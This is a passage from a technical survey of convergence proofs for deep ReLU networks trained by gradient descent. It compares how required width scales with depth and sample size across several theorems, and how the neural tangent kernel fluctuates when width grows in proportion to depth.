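In the linear proof, progress depended on the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix P(t). Here the corresponding statement is Theorem 3. It says that, whenever the weights are within a small enough distance of their starting values, the squared norm of the gradient is at least of order

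(δm/(d_out n²)) · F,

where F is the loss. The squared norm of the gradient equals eᵀP(t)e, with e the vector of errors, so Theorem 3 is a lower bound on P(t) in the direction of the current error. It also implies that every point near the start where the gradient vanishes has zero loss.

The proof uses only W_L, the last trained matrix. For a neuron in that layer with incoming weights w and outgoing weights b, the gradient with respect to w is the sum of (b·eᵢ)hᵢ over the inputs i for which the neuron is active. Here hᵢ is the vector that reaches the layer from input i, and eᵢ is the error on that input. These terms could cancel, which would make the gradient small even when the errors are large.

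Let i* be the input with the largest error, and consider neurons for which w·h_{i*} is within about δ/(n√m) of zero. A fraction of order δ/n of neurons qualify. The other inputs are separated from i*, so for each of them w·hⱼ has a random part of size at least about δ/√m, and the chance that it is also that close to zero is of order 1/n. With suitable constants, such a neuron has a good chance of being near its switching point for i* alone. Moving w slightly along h_{i*} then opens or closes the gate for that one input and changes the gradient by (b·e_{i*})h_{i*}. The gradients on the two sides of the switching point cannot both be much smaller than this change, and w is about equally likely to be on either side.

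Each useful neuron thus contributes about ‖e_{i*}‖²/d_out to the squared gradient norm, and there are about δm/n such neurons. The largest squared error, ‖e_{i*}‖², is at least the average, which is of order F/n. Multiplying the contribution per neuron by the number of neurons gives the bound in Theorem 3.

So far the argument treats the errors as fixed, although they depend on the same random weights. A fine grid over all possible error vectors extends the result from one fixed set of errors to all of them. *On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, uses this method. A recurrent network uses the same weight matrix at every step, which makes its layers much harder to treat as independent. The lower bound in that paper is smaller by a factor proportional to (nL)^14, whereas the lower bound in Theorem 3 has no factor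 of L.

That absence is also a weakness of the bound. In a linear network, all L layers move the outputs in a helpful direction, and the eigenvalues of P(t) grow in proportion to L. The bound in Theorem 3 includes the contribution of only one layer.

The lower bound on the gradient must still be extended from the starting weights to nearby ones. For this, the change in the gradient, which the relative error ω^(1/3)L² controls, must be smaller than the gradient itself. The lower bound depends on n and δ but not on L, so for fixed n and δ, ω must be at most a constant times L⁻⁶.

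### Semi-smoothness

Even when the gradient is large, a gradient descent step may not reduce the loss, because the loss could curve upwards within the step. For a smooth function, the usual bound on the change over a step is the inner product of the gradient with the step, plus an error proportional to the square of the step's length. The loss of a ReLU network has kinks, so its slope can reverse in the middle of a step, however short, as the slope of |w| does at zero. The error is then proportional to the step's length.

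Theorem 4 adds a term for this. If ‖W′‖ denotes the largest singular value among the changes to the layers, then, up to constants on the last two terms,

F(W + W′) ≤ F(W) + ⟨∇F(W), W′⟩ + ω^(1/3)L² √(nm log m/d_out) · ‖W′‖ · √F(W) + (nL²m/d_out) · ‖W′‖².

Allen-Zhu and colleagues call this semi-smoothness. The third term accounts for the kinks, and its factor ω^(1/3)L² comes from the count of switched gates. Since ω shrinks like 1/√m, this factor shrinks like m^(−1/6), so a wide network behaves almost like a smooth function. This slow rate is a major reason the required width is so large. The last term contains L² because all L layers can move at once and their effects on the output add up before squaring.

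A variant of the theorem shows where the third term comes from. *The effect of Leaky ReLUs on the training and generalization* (2024) follows the same proof for activation functions with slope 1 for positive inputs and slope α for negative ones. The jump in slope at zero is 1 − α, which is 1 for ReLU and 2 for the absolute value (α = −1). A larger jump increases the error in the semi-smoothness bound, but it also raises the lower bound on the gradient, because a switched gate then changes the gradient by more. In that analysis the second effect outweighs the first, and negative values of α give a better bound on the decay of the loss than ReLU does.

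### Why the weights stay near their start

The proof is by induction on the steps, much like the linear proof. Suppose the weights have stayed within ω of their starting values so far. The next step is W′ = −η∇F, and the first-order term in Theorem 4 lowers the loss by η‖∇F‖². By Theorem 3, this decrease is at least of order η · δm/(d_out n²) · F.

The kink term is smaller than this gain if ω is small enough, for the same reason that the gradient bound survives the movement. The quadratic term is smaller if η is small enough. Each layer's squared gradient is at most of order nmF/d_out, so the quadratic term is at most of order η²n²L²m²F/d_out², and it stays below the gain if η is at most of order δd_out/(n⁴L²m). With that learning rate, every step multiplies the loss by at most

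1 − Ω(δ²/(n⁶L²)),

which gives the n⁶L²/δ² steps that Zou and Gu report. If δ is of order 1/L, the number of steps grows like L⁴, whereas in Du and Hu's theorem it does not depend on depth. The learning rate has to be safe for L layers moving together, while the guaranteed gain comes from one of them.

It remains to check that the weights have not left the ball. The distance they travel is at most the sum of η‖∇F‖ over the steps. The gradient is at most a constant times √(nmF/d_out), and √F falls geometrically, so the sum is at most the first term divided by the rate of decay. The starting loss is of order n, apart from logarithms. Putting this in, the learning rate cancels, and the total movement is at most of order

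ω = n³√d_out/(δ√m).

A wide enough network keeps this below the limit that the other steps impose on ω, and the induction closes.

With small batches, the loss can rise at some steps, so the induction cannot establish a fixed decrease at every step. The proof of Theorem 2 instead tracks the logarithm of the loss, which falls on average by a fixed amount per step, and again uses martingale concentration to show that random rises do not accumulate.

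### Where the powers of L come from

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also use these bounds to prove a stronger result than convergence. Theorem 5 compares the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. As long as the weights stay within ω of where they started, the gradient of an output and the tangent kernel each differ from their initial values by a relative error of at most about ω^(1/3)L³. If this error is small, training the network is nearly the same as linear regression with a fixed kernel.

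The table lists how each requirement depends on depth, ignoring logarithms and holding n and d_out fixed. Since the theorem requires δ ≤ c/L, the last column gives the actual dependence.

| Requirement | Condition | Power of L in the width, δ fixed | Power of L, δ = c/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors keep their lengths | m ≥ C · L log(nL) | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs stay at least δ/2 apart | m ≥ C · L log(nL)/δ⁶ | 1 | 7 |
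| The loss falls at every step | ω at most of order L⁻⁶ | 12 | 20 |
| The tangent kernel barely changes | ω at most of order L⁻⁹ | 18 | 20 |

The twelfth power of L appears in Zou and Gu's restatement, and it agrees with setting ω, which is of order 1/√m, equal to L⁻⁶. The paper of Allen-Zhu and colleagues does not state the seventh, eighteenth or twentieth powers, which follow from solving the lemmas' conditions for m. Setting δ = c/L in Lemma 7.5 gives L⁷. Requiring ω^(1/3)L³ to be below a constant gives L¹⁸, because ω must then be below L⁻⁹ and m above L¹⁸. The twentieth powers come from including the factors of 1/δ, eight in Zou and Gu's width and two in the square of the movement bound.

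Random matrix products account for only a small part of this width requirement. Near-isometry on n inputs at every layer requires a width of order L log(nL), since the log-variance 5L/m must be small compared with 1/log(nL). The products also shrink angles between inputs to order 1/L, and a middle product can stretch its most favourable direction by a factor of √L.

The remaining powers come from how the proof combines these facts. It assumes that the changes in all L layers line up, that each points in the direction the next layers stretch most, and that they are concentrated on the neurons easiest to switch. Without the last assumption, a change of length s could spread evenly over the m neurons. It would then move each weighted sum by about s/√m and switch a fraction of about s of the gates, instead of s^(2/3). With s = ωL^(3/2), the relative error in the backward product becomes ω^(1/2)L^(9/4),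 so ω could be as large as L^(−9/2), and the width would need to grow like L⁹ instead of L¹². This is a rough estimate, since nobody has shown that gradient descent spreads its changes so evenly.

The powers of L also differ between proofs that follow the same plan. Zou and colleagues use a learning rate proportional to 1/L⁹, while the gradient descent theorem of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song uses one proportional to 1/L². Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to reduce the exponents, but they write that they know several ways to do so that would complicate the proof.

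## Later width bounds for ReLU networks

The width required by the theorem of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song grows like n²⁴L¹²/δ⁸. Later proofs cut the power of n from 24 to 8, and for data with a suitable margin they replaced it with a logarithm. They did not reduce the power of L, and 12 still appears to be the lowest exponent proved for ordinary gradient descent on a ReLU network.

### An exponential bound for smooth activations

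Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, posted a convergence theorem in the same month as Allen-Zhu and colleagues. It covers smooth activation functions such as softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and gradient descent trains every layer. The width must be at least of order

2^O(L) · n⁴/λ⁴,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue that the last hidden layer's part of the Gram matrix would have at infinite width.

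The exponential width requirement comes from comparing the network with its infinite-width limit. At finite width, the inner products between hidden vectors in the first layer differ slightly from their limiting values, and the proof allows each later layer to multiply this error by a constant. The error may grow by a factor of 2^O(L) over L layers, so it must start exponentially small. Random errors shrink like 1/√m with the width m, so the width must be exponentially large in L. Du and colleagues note that a careful analysis of ReLU might avoid this, and the martingale argument of Allen-Zhu and colleagues does avoid it for the lengths of the hidden vectors. Residual connections reduce the constant to 1 + O(1/L), which makes the bound polynomial.

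A width bound exponential in L can still be smaller than a polynomial one if the network is not very deep. Du and colleagues compare the two theorems for 16 layers and a million images, ignoring λ and δ. Their bound of n⁴ · 2^O(L) is smaller than n²⁴L¹² unless each layer contributes a factor of more than about 250 million. But λ can add further powers of n. For two-layer ReLU networks, Zou and Gu give a lower bound on λ of order δ/n², which would turn n⁴/λ⁴ into n¹²/δ⁴.

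### Two versions of one theorem

The 2018 theorem of Zou and colleagues states only that the width is polynomial, but its proof gives n²⁶L³⁸/δ⁸. Part of the exponent 38 comes from loose bounds on the random matrix products. The proof bounds each layer's length error separately and adds the bounds, so it guarantees lengths only to within about L/√m instead of √(L/m). It also allows a product of middle layers to stretch a vector by a factor of order L instead of √L. The proof also requires the weights to move by at most about n⁻⁹L⁻¹⁷δ³, and the training time it can guarantee within that range is proportional to the square of this distance, divided by L⁴. The square contributes L³⁴ to the width and the division contributes L⁴.

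The journal version, *Gradient descent optimizes over-parameterized deep ReLU networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2019), lowers the width bound to n¹⁴L¹⁶/δ⁴ and the number of steps to n⁵L³/δ. These figures are for classifying every training example correctly with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), where the label y is 1 or −1. A misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, so an average loss below (log 2)/n means that every example is classified correctly. For a much smaller loss ε, the width bound grows in proportion to 1/ε.

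### A tighter gradient bound and a shorter path

Zou and Gu kept the setting of Allen-Zhu and colleagues and improved two steps of the proof.

The original lower bound on the gradient counts only the neurons near their switching point for the input with the largest error. Zou and Gu observe that each of the n inputs has such a group of neurons, and that the groups do not overlap. Summing over the groups replaces the largest squared error, which may be as small as F/n for a loss of F, with the sum of the squared errors, which is of order F. This improves the lower bound by a factor of n.

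The second change concerns the distance the weights travel. Allen-Zhu and colleagues bound the length of each step by the largest gradient possible at the current loss, and then sum a geometric series. But a large gradient also lowers the loss quickly, so long steps cannot go on for long. A step of length η‖∇F‖ lowers the loss by about η‖∇F‖², and the gradient is at least a constant c times √F. The step therefore lowers √F by at least about c/2 times its own length:

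step length ≤ (2/c) · (√F before the step − √F after it),

up to a constant factor. In the sum over all steps, the intermediate values of √F cancel, and the total distance is at most of order √F(0)/c, where F(0) is the starting loss. It falls from about n³/(δ√m) to n/√(δm), for a fixed output dimension.

The two changes reduce the required width to n⁸L¹²/δ⁴ and the number of steps to n²L²/δ · log(1/ε). For 1,000 samples, ten layers and a separation of 0.1, the required width drops from 10⁹² to 10⁴⁰. With random batches of b examples, the width bound weakens to n¹⁷L¹²/(b⁴δ⁸), because the weights may move farther and the learning rate must be smaller.

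Neither change affects the power of L, which comes from the gates that switch during training.

### Data with a margin

The largest improvement in how the width depends on n requires a stronger assumption about the data. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, study two-class problems with the logistic loss. They assume that a single direction in weight space improves the network's output on nearly every training example. To first order, a unit step in this direction must raise y f(x) by at least γ√m, where the margin γ is a constant. Some weights with a small loss then lie within a distance of order 1/(γ√m) of the initial weights, up to logarithmic factors.

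The proof follows the distance to these reference weights, W̄, instead of the Gram matrix. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, write the main step as

‖W(t+1) − W̄‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W̄‖² − ηF(W(t)) + 3ηF(W̄),

where F is now the average loss. As long as the current loss is more than three times the loss at W̄, each step brings the weights closer to W̄. The starting distance is finite, so the loss cannot stay high for long. The logistic loss is convex in the network's output, so the argument only needs the network to be roughly linear in its weights, with an approximation error below a constant. The earlier proofs needed an error that shrinks with n.

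The resulting width depends on n only through logarithms. Li and colleagues report that it is L²²/γ⁸ in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, and they lower it to L¹⁶/γ⁸ by controlling the switched gates more tightly. They keep the output weights fixed and start the last hidden layer as two identical halves with opposite output signs, so the initial output is exactly zero.

In exchange, convergence is slower, with the number of steps growing like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε). The margin may also shrink as data are added, especially if the labels are noisy. If the training data are merely non-degenerate, the width that Chen and colleagues require goes back up to n¹²L²². Because γ depends on the gradients of the untrained network, it can change with depth, and the exponents 16 and 22 describe the growth with L only if γ stays the same.

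### One wide layer

In Nguyen's theorem, gradient descent trains all the layers, but only the last hidden layer has to be wide. The proof uses only the part of the Gram matrix that comes from the output weights, which consists of the inner products between the last hidden vectors. If that layer has at least n neurons, this part can have full rank, and convergence follows if the hidden vectors do not move too far. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so the proof does not have to count switched gates.

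If the other hidden layers have width w and the inputs have dimension d, the last hidden layer needs about n³ · max(w, d)³ neurons. Nguyen treats the depth L as a constant. His method bounds the movement of the hidden vectors by the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values. With his scaling, each of these is about 2 for square Gaussian matrices, so the constant he leaves out grows exponentially with L.

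### The bounds side by side

The table also lists a theorem from *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues, 2021). It is the only one listed with a width linear in L, but it applies to networks whose gates do not change during training. All entries omit constants, logarithms in the width, and the output dimension.

| Theorem | Network | Width | Steps | Condition on the data | Wide layers |
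|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | ReLU | n²⁴L¹²/δ⁸ | n⁶L²/δ² · log(1/ε) | All inputs δ apart | All hidden |
| Du and colleagues | Smooth activation | 2^O(L) · n⁴/λ⁴ | 2^O(L) · n²/λ² · log(1/ε) | λ > 0 | All hidden |
| Zou and colleagues, 2018 | ReLU | n²⁶L³⁸/δ⁸ | n⁸L⁹/δ² | Inputs with different labels δ apart | All hidden |
| Zou and colleagues, 2019 | ReLU | n¹⁴L¹⁶/δ⁴ | n⁵L³/δ | Inputs with different labels δ apart | All hidden |
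| Zou and Gu | ReLU | n⁸L¹²/δ⁴ | n²L²/δ · log(1/ε) | All inputs δ apart | All hidden |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU | L²²/γ⁸ | L²/(γ²ε) | Margin γ | All hidden |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU | L¹⁶/γ⁸ | L/(γ²ε) | Margin γ | All hidden |
| Nguyen | ReLU, L constant | n³ · max(w, d)³ | Proportional to log(1/ε) | Independent random inputs | Last hidden |
| Noy and colleagues | Fixed gates | n²L | log(n³L/ε) | Bounded inner products, L at least of order log n | All hidden |

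The exponents 12, 16 and 22 come from bounds of the same form. Each proof requires a network wide enough to stay close to linear in its weights, and the error of the linear approximation is at most Lᵃ/m^(1/6), apart from factors that don't involve L. Keeping this bound below a constant requires a width of L^(6a). The value of a is 2 in the proofs of Allen-Zhu and colleagues and of Zou and Gu, 8/3 in the 2019 proof of Zou and colleagues and the proof of Li and colleagues, and 11/3 in the proof of Chen and colleagues.

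The sixth root comes from the worst-case count of switched gates. Because of this root, halving the error takes 64 times the width, and any loose factor in the analysis of depth is raised to the sixth power in the final bound.

For the theorems that assume a separation δ, the required width grows faster with depth than the table suggests, because their proofs, like that of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, work only when δ is at most of order 1/L. With δ = c/L, the required width grows like L¹⁶ in Zou and Gu's theorem and like L²⁰ in the 2019 theorem.

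### Fixed gates and a width linear in depth

Noy and colleagues analyse a surrogate network they call GReLU, which has two sets of random weight matrices. The first set is fixed and forms a ReLU network used only to determine which gates are open in each layer for each input. The second set carries the signal through those gates, and gradient descent trains only this set.

For each training input, the surrogate is then a product of weight matrices and fixed diagonal matrices, much like a deep linear network. Its gates can't switch, so the error with the sixth root disappears. Their theorem gives convergence at a width of order n²L times the output dimension. This fits Du and Hu's result that products of Gaussian matrices need a width proportional to L, and it suggests that the other eleven powers of L come from the possibility that gates switch.

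The factor n²L comes from interference between training examples. A step that reduces the error on one example also changes the outputs on the others, by an amount that depends on the overlap between their signals. The proof requires each overlap, relative to an example's overlap with itself, to be at most about 1/(2n), so that the overlaps together cannot cancel the progress. Random fluctuations produce an overlap of about √(L/m) after L layers, which is below 1/n when the width m exceeds n²L.

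Even for the surrogate, the proof gives a width linear in L only up to a certain depth. Its bound on the probability of failure contains the factor exp(−θm/(4L) + 6√m), where θ is below 1/5. The exponent is negative only if m is above 14,400L². At m = n²L, this holds as long as L is below n²/14,400, or about 170,000 layers for 50,000 examples, which covers every practical network. But as depth grows without limit on a fixed training set, the proof requires a width quadratic in L.

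The part of the overlap that does not vanish with width raises a more serious doubt. If two inputs are perpendicular, the cosine between their signals after the first gates is 0.32. Each later layer multiplies the overlap by the share of open gates that the two inputs have in common. This share is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs at that layer in the untrained network that sets the gates. As the angle shrinks like 3π/L, these factors approach 1, and the overlap falls only like 1/L³. By this calculation it is still about 2 per cent after 10 layers and about 0.01 per cent after 100. The proof's condition would then hold for fewer than 30 examples at depth 10 and about 5,000 at depth 100, and the depth would have to grow like the cube root of n. The theorem's condition that L be at least of order log n therefore looks too weak, which also puts the logarithmic number of steps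 in doubt. The surrogate might still converge with a smaller learning rate and more steps.

### From the surrogate to a ReLU network

Noy and colleagues also prove that, at any point in training, the surrogate can be converted into a ReLU network of the same size with the same outputs on the training set. They find the ReLU network's weights by solving systems of linear equations, which is possible because the layers have more neurons than there are training examples. On this basis, they describe the result in the abstract and list of contributions as a guarantee for deep ReLU networks.

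This two-stage procedure is guaranteed to produce a ReLU network that fits the data. The guarantee is weak because the last hidden vectors of a random ReLU network wider than n are typically linearly independent, so a single least-squares fit of the output weights can match any targets without gradient descent. The two networks also agree only on the training inputs. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the researchers converted the surrogate halfway through training. The training loss continued smoothly, but the test loss dropped sharply, so the conversion had changed the network's outputs on inputs outside the training set.

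The theorem implies nothing about gradient descent on an ordinary ReLU network, whose gates depend on the weights and so can switch during training. Extending it would require showing that few gates switch, and the known way to show this reintroduces the sixth root and the large powers of L. At practical widths many gates do switch. On a data set of 241,600 running times of matrix multiplications, Noy and colleagues found that 20 to 25 per cent of a ReLU network's gates changed from one epoch to the next, and the share kept rising. The theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues allows about one in 10,000 to change over the whole of training at depth 100.

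In one experiment, Noy and colleagues trained both the surrogate and an ordinary ReLU network with four layers on 100 random examples, so n²L was 40,000. At a width of 40,000, all five runs reached zero error for both networks, while no run with a narrower network did. They take this as some evidence that their bound is tight, but acknowledge that far smaller learning rates might let narrower networks converge. The experiment used a single depth, so it does not test how the width must grow with L.

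### Results from 2025 and 2026

No theorem from these two years appears to give a width linear in depth, even up to logarithms, for ordinary gradient descent on ReLU networks. The lowest proved exponents of L are 12 for the squared loss with δ fixed, and 16 for the logistic loss with a fixed margin. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves the best possible rates of error on new data for deep ReLU networks, with both full and random batches, but for widths polynomial in L, n and the input dimension.

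Two other results have smaller powers of L, but they prove less. In *MLPs at the EOC*, Terjék (2025) studies how close the tangent kernel of an untrained network is to its infinite-width limit, for ReLU and related activation functions. He concludes that an accurate approximation requires the width of the k-th layer to grow like k². The sum of the reciprocal widths then stays bounded at any depth, which is Hanin's condition for bounded fluctuations. Equal widths proportional to L also keep that sum bounded, so the quadratic growth may be an artifact of the method. The result covers the kernel only at initialization, not how it changes during training.

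Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, build on an earlier result about a region around the initial weights, which exists if the width is at least of order L³. Gradient descent with a shrinking learning rate stays in this region, but the earlier result guarantees only slow convergence to a point where the gradient vanishes. Aich and colleagues prove linear convergence under further conditions. The tangent kernel must be well conditioned at the start and change slowly within the region, the weights must stay in the region when the learning rate is constant, and the loss must be smooth there. ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness condition in general, because they have kinks.

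They assume this last condition rather than deriving it from the width, and it failed in one of their experiments. A network of width 1,024, trained on two classes of MNIST digits at a learning rate of 0.001, left the region, and its weights ended up 1.870 from their starting values. At half that rate, the weights ended up only 0.158 away, and the kernel stayed well conditioned.

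## Width proportional to depth

If the width m is a fixed multiple of the depth L, then L/m stays constant as the network grows. Wider layers fluctuate less, but the number of layers grows in proportion, so for a ReLU network β stays at 5L/m. Almost all the ReLU theorems in the previous section require far greater widths. Whether gradient descent still works at a fixed ratio depends largely on the tangent kernel, which then varies with the random initialization and changes during training.

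### The kernel of an untrained network

For a single input x, the tangent kernel K(x, x) is the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to every weight and bias. If x is the only training example, K is the Gram matrix P(t) and determines the speed of learning and the largest safe learning rate. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that, as the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, K becomes the same for every random initialization and stays constant during training.

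When depth and width grow together, K remains random, as Hanin and Nica (2019) proved in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*. They consider ReLU networks with one output and with biases that start at zero. The mean of K is L(1/2 + ‖x‖²/n₀), where n₀ is the input dimension, and it does not depend on the width. The mean square does. If K were constant, its mean square would equal the square of its mean, but in fact

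E[K²] / E[K]² = exp(5L/m), up to constant factors.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, calculated the limit of this ratio exactly. If ρ stands for L/m and the input dimension is small compared with the width, the limit is

(e^(5ρ) / 2ρ) · [1 − (1 − e^(−4ρ)) / (4ρ)].

For small ρ this is about 1 + 11ρ/3. For large ρ it is smaller than exp(5ρ) by a factor of about 2ρ, so the simpler formula is accurate to within a constant factor only while L/m stays bounded.

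The exponents 5 and 4 come from comparing two layers. Ignoring biases, layer i contributes to K the squared length of the signal that enters it, times the squared length of the derivative that comes back to it from the output. K² is a sum over pairs of these contributions, from layers i < j. Both contain the same forward factors before layer i and the same backward factors after layer j. Each of these random factors has mean 1 and variance 5/m, so its square averages 1 + 5/m. Between the two layers, layer j's contribution contains forward factors and layer i's contains backward factors. These act on different vectors and share little except the gates, so the product of a forward and a backward factor averages only 1 + 1/m. The pair therefore contributes about exp(5L/m − 4(j − i)/m), and averaging over all pairs gives the exact limit.

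Hanin and Nica prove their version by counting paths, as they did for the length of a vector. K² is a sum over four paths in two pairs, and both paths in a pair must pass through the weight being differentiated. As before, paths can meet at a neuron and pair up differently afterward, so each layer contributes a factor of about 1 + 5/m.

The table applies the exact limit to a network of 100 layers.

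| Width m | L/m | E[K²] / E[K]² | Standard deviation of K, as a multiple of its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 56 | 7.4 |

K is never negative, so a standard deviation of 7.4 times the mean implies that, at width 100, K is far below the mean in most networks and far above it in a few. A learning rate chosen for the mean K is therefore unsuitable for almost all of these networks.

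Seleznova and Kutyniok tested their theory on simulated networks of width 100, 200 and 500, with 500 random starts for each configuration. They set the input dimension equal to the width, which gives the exact limit more terms but the same exponential growth. The simulations matched this limit closely once the networks were reasonably wide and deep.

They also varied the weight variance. Below the usual 2/m, the ratio E[K²]/E[K]² tends to 1 whatever the value of L/m, so the kernel becomes deterministic. But with a variance of 1/m, the squared length of signals and gradients halves at every layer, and the weights of a deep network contribute almost nothing to K. The rest of K comes from the biases, 97 per cent of it from those in the last five layers. The kernel values for two different inputs also become nearly equal to the values for one input paired with itself. A matrix whose entries are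 all nearly equal has very small eigenvalues, so the network learns to tell inputs apart very slowly. At 2/m and above, the fluctuations grow exponentially in L/m.

### The kernel after one step

Hanin and Nica also calculated how much the first gradient step changes K, for the squared loss on the single example x. For an input of length 1, the average change relative to the average of K is

η · (L²/(m n₀)) · exp(5L/m),

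up to constant factors. If the coordinates of x are instead of typical size 1, so that ‖x‖² is about n₀, their general formula gives the same expression without n₀. Since K is of order L for such an input, η can be at most of order 1/L before the output overshoots, and the relative change is then of order (L/m) · exp(5L/m). It vanishes if the depth is fixed and the width grows, but not if the two grow in proportion.

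The target y has no effect on this average. The change in K is proportional to f(x) − y, and flipping the signs of the last layer's weights flips the sign of the part containing y but leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged, so that part averages to zero. The rest comes from moving the network's random initial output towards zero, which shrinks the kernel on average. In a single draw of the weights, the part containing y can be of similar size, so the theorem accounts for only some of the change in K.

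According to Seleznova and Kutyniok, the relative change in the kernel at the first step tends to zero when the weight variance is below 2/m and to infinity when it is above 2/m. However, their training experiments show that the kernel can change substantially after a first step that barely changes it. They trained ReLU networks with 20 layers of width 300 on MNIST, using Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and initial weight variances of 1/m, 2/m and 2.2/m. At the start, the kernel between two images does not depend on whether they show the same digit. During training it became larger for images of the same digit than for images of different digits, and it changed fastest in the early epochs. This happened even in the networks that started at 1/m.

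A kernel that adapts to the labels may be an advantage, since fixed kernels cannot learn features. Hanin and Nica conjecture that in some range where L/m is small but not zero, networks are stable enough to train and their kernels still change enough to learn from the data.

### Frozen and bounded kernels

Some convergence proofs approximate training by linear regression with a fixed kernel. This approximation requires K to be almost the same in every draw and to hardly change during training, so L/m has to go to zero. For a ReLU network, the standard deviation of K is about √(11L/(3m)) times its mean when L/m is small, so reducing it to a tenth of the mean requires a width of about 370L. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, work in this regime, with widths that grow much faster than the depth. Even there, as the depth increases, the infinite-width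 kernel loses its ability to distinguish inputs outside the training set, and the predictions on them become trivial. They avoid this by letting the depth grow at a suitable rate with the number of samples and stopping training early.

Du and Hu's theorem for deep linear networks requires only that the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix stay between fixed multiples of Lσ² and L‖X‖², so the kernel can differ between draws and move during training. The two-layer comparison above, applied to a linear network, gives the kernel for one input a relative variance of about 4L/(3m). At m = 100L, its relative standard deviation is therefore about 12 per cent, whether the network has 100 layers or 10,000.

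At such a fixed ratio, the theorem's bound on the failure probability, exp(−Ω(m/L)), stays constant as the network grows, whereas it would shrink if L/m went to zero. The width condition also contains an L log L term, so any fixed ratio eventually fails to meet it, but only once log L exceeds the factor that depends on the data. In the earlier example with r = 20, d_out = 10 and κ = 1, that factor is at least 200, and log L reaches 200 at a depth of about 7 × 10⁸⁶.

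No one has proved that gradient descent converges for ReLU networks of width m = CL, where L is the depth and C is a constant, even a very large one. The main theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues does not require the kernel to stay fixed during training, but its worst-case count of the ReLU gates that might switch is too loose for the proof to work at that width.

### L/m as an effective depth

In the 2023 paper that found a dependence on L/m for smooth activation functions too, Hanin expands the statistics of a random network in powers of 1/m. The leading term is the Gaussian distribution of an infinitely wide network, and the corrections satisfy recursions from one layer to the next. With one input, for example, let κ₄ be the variance of the mean squared signal in a layer. Moving up one layer gives

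κ₄(next layer) = T/m + χ² · κ₄(this layer) + terms of order 1/m².

Here T measures the new randomness that the layer adds, and χ measures how strongly a deviation in the incoming signal persists. Choosing the weight variance so that signals neither grow nor die out makes χ equal, or very close, to 1. Each layer then adds its own randomness while keeping what came before, so a correction of order 1/m grows to order L/m after L layers. In general, terms of order 1/mᵏ often grow like Lᵏ, so the expansion parameter is L/m, which Hanin calls the effective depth. A network of depth 100 and width 1,000 has the same effective depth, 0.1, as one of depth 10 and width 100.

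For ReLU, χ is exactly 1 and the relative variance adds up to β = 5L/m. For the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), the total is 2L/(3m). Tanh is almost linear near zero, so each layer adds 2/m, as a linear layer would. But tanh flattens for large inputs, so it compresses signals that have grown too large and partly undoes earlier deviations. At layer ℓ this removes about 2/ℓ of the accumulated relative variance, which reduces the total to a third of its value for a linear network. The relative variance of the squared derivative with respect to one input coordinate is larger, with a leading correction of 8L/(3m).

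These formulas are accurate for a fixed depth and a large width. Their error terms of order 1/m² and beyond may depend on L, so they do not prove that a limit exists when L and m grow in proportion. Hanin conjectures that such a limit exists for general activation functions. Many of the ideas come from a monograph he wrote with Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, which also calculates, at a physicist's level of rigour, how the kernel changes during training and what the trained network computes. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025), in the same line of work, reports simulations of four-layer networks with up to five million random starts each, which isolate the effect of width at one small depth.

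For linear networks the proportional limit has a simple description. Treat t = ℓ/m as a continuous time that runs from 0 to L/m. The squared length q of a signal then satisfies the stochastic differential equation

dq = √2 · q · dB,

where B is Brownian motion, and its solution is the log-normal law with log-variance 2t. With several inputs, q becomes the matrix Q of inner products between their signals. Each layer adds random changes with mean zero to Q, and the covariance of the changes in Q_ab and Q_cd is (Q_ac Q_bd + Q_ad Q_bc)/m.

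Li, Nica and Roy derived an equation of this type for nonlinear networks. An ordinary ReLU network has no useful equation like this, because its layers align inputs even at infinite width, and the angles between inputs drop to zero immediately in the limit. Li, Nica and Roy therefore make the activation function closer to linear as the network grows, so that angles shrink at the same pace as lengths fluctuate. Hanin suggests rescaling the distances between inputs instead.

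### Learning rates in deeper networks

The learning rate of order 1/L in Du and Hu's theorem applies when the hidden vectors hardly move. If they do move, the safe rate can fall faster with depth. *Depth Dependence of μP Learning Rates in ReLU MLPs* (Jelassi, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) studies ReLU networks whose last layer starts with much smaller weights, of variance 1/m². This scaling, known as μP (maximal update parametrisation), allows a network to learn features even at infinite width. A common rule for μP is to choose the largest learning rate at which one step changes the inputs to the hidden neurons by an amount of order 1.

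Jelassi and colleagues prove that, after one step on one example, the mean squared change in layer ℓ is cη²ℓ³ for some constant c, with a relative error of order 1/ℓ. The largest safe learning rate is therefore proportional to L^(−3/2) and does not depend on the width. A network four times as deep needs a learning rate eight times smaller, compared with four times smaller if the rate were proportional to 1/L. The theorem assumes that L/m stays below a fixed bound, and the constants depend on that bound.

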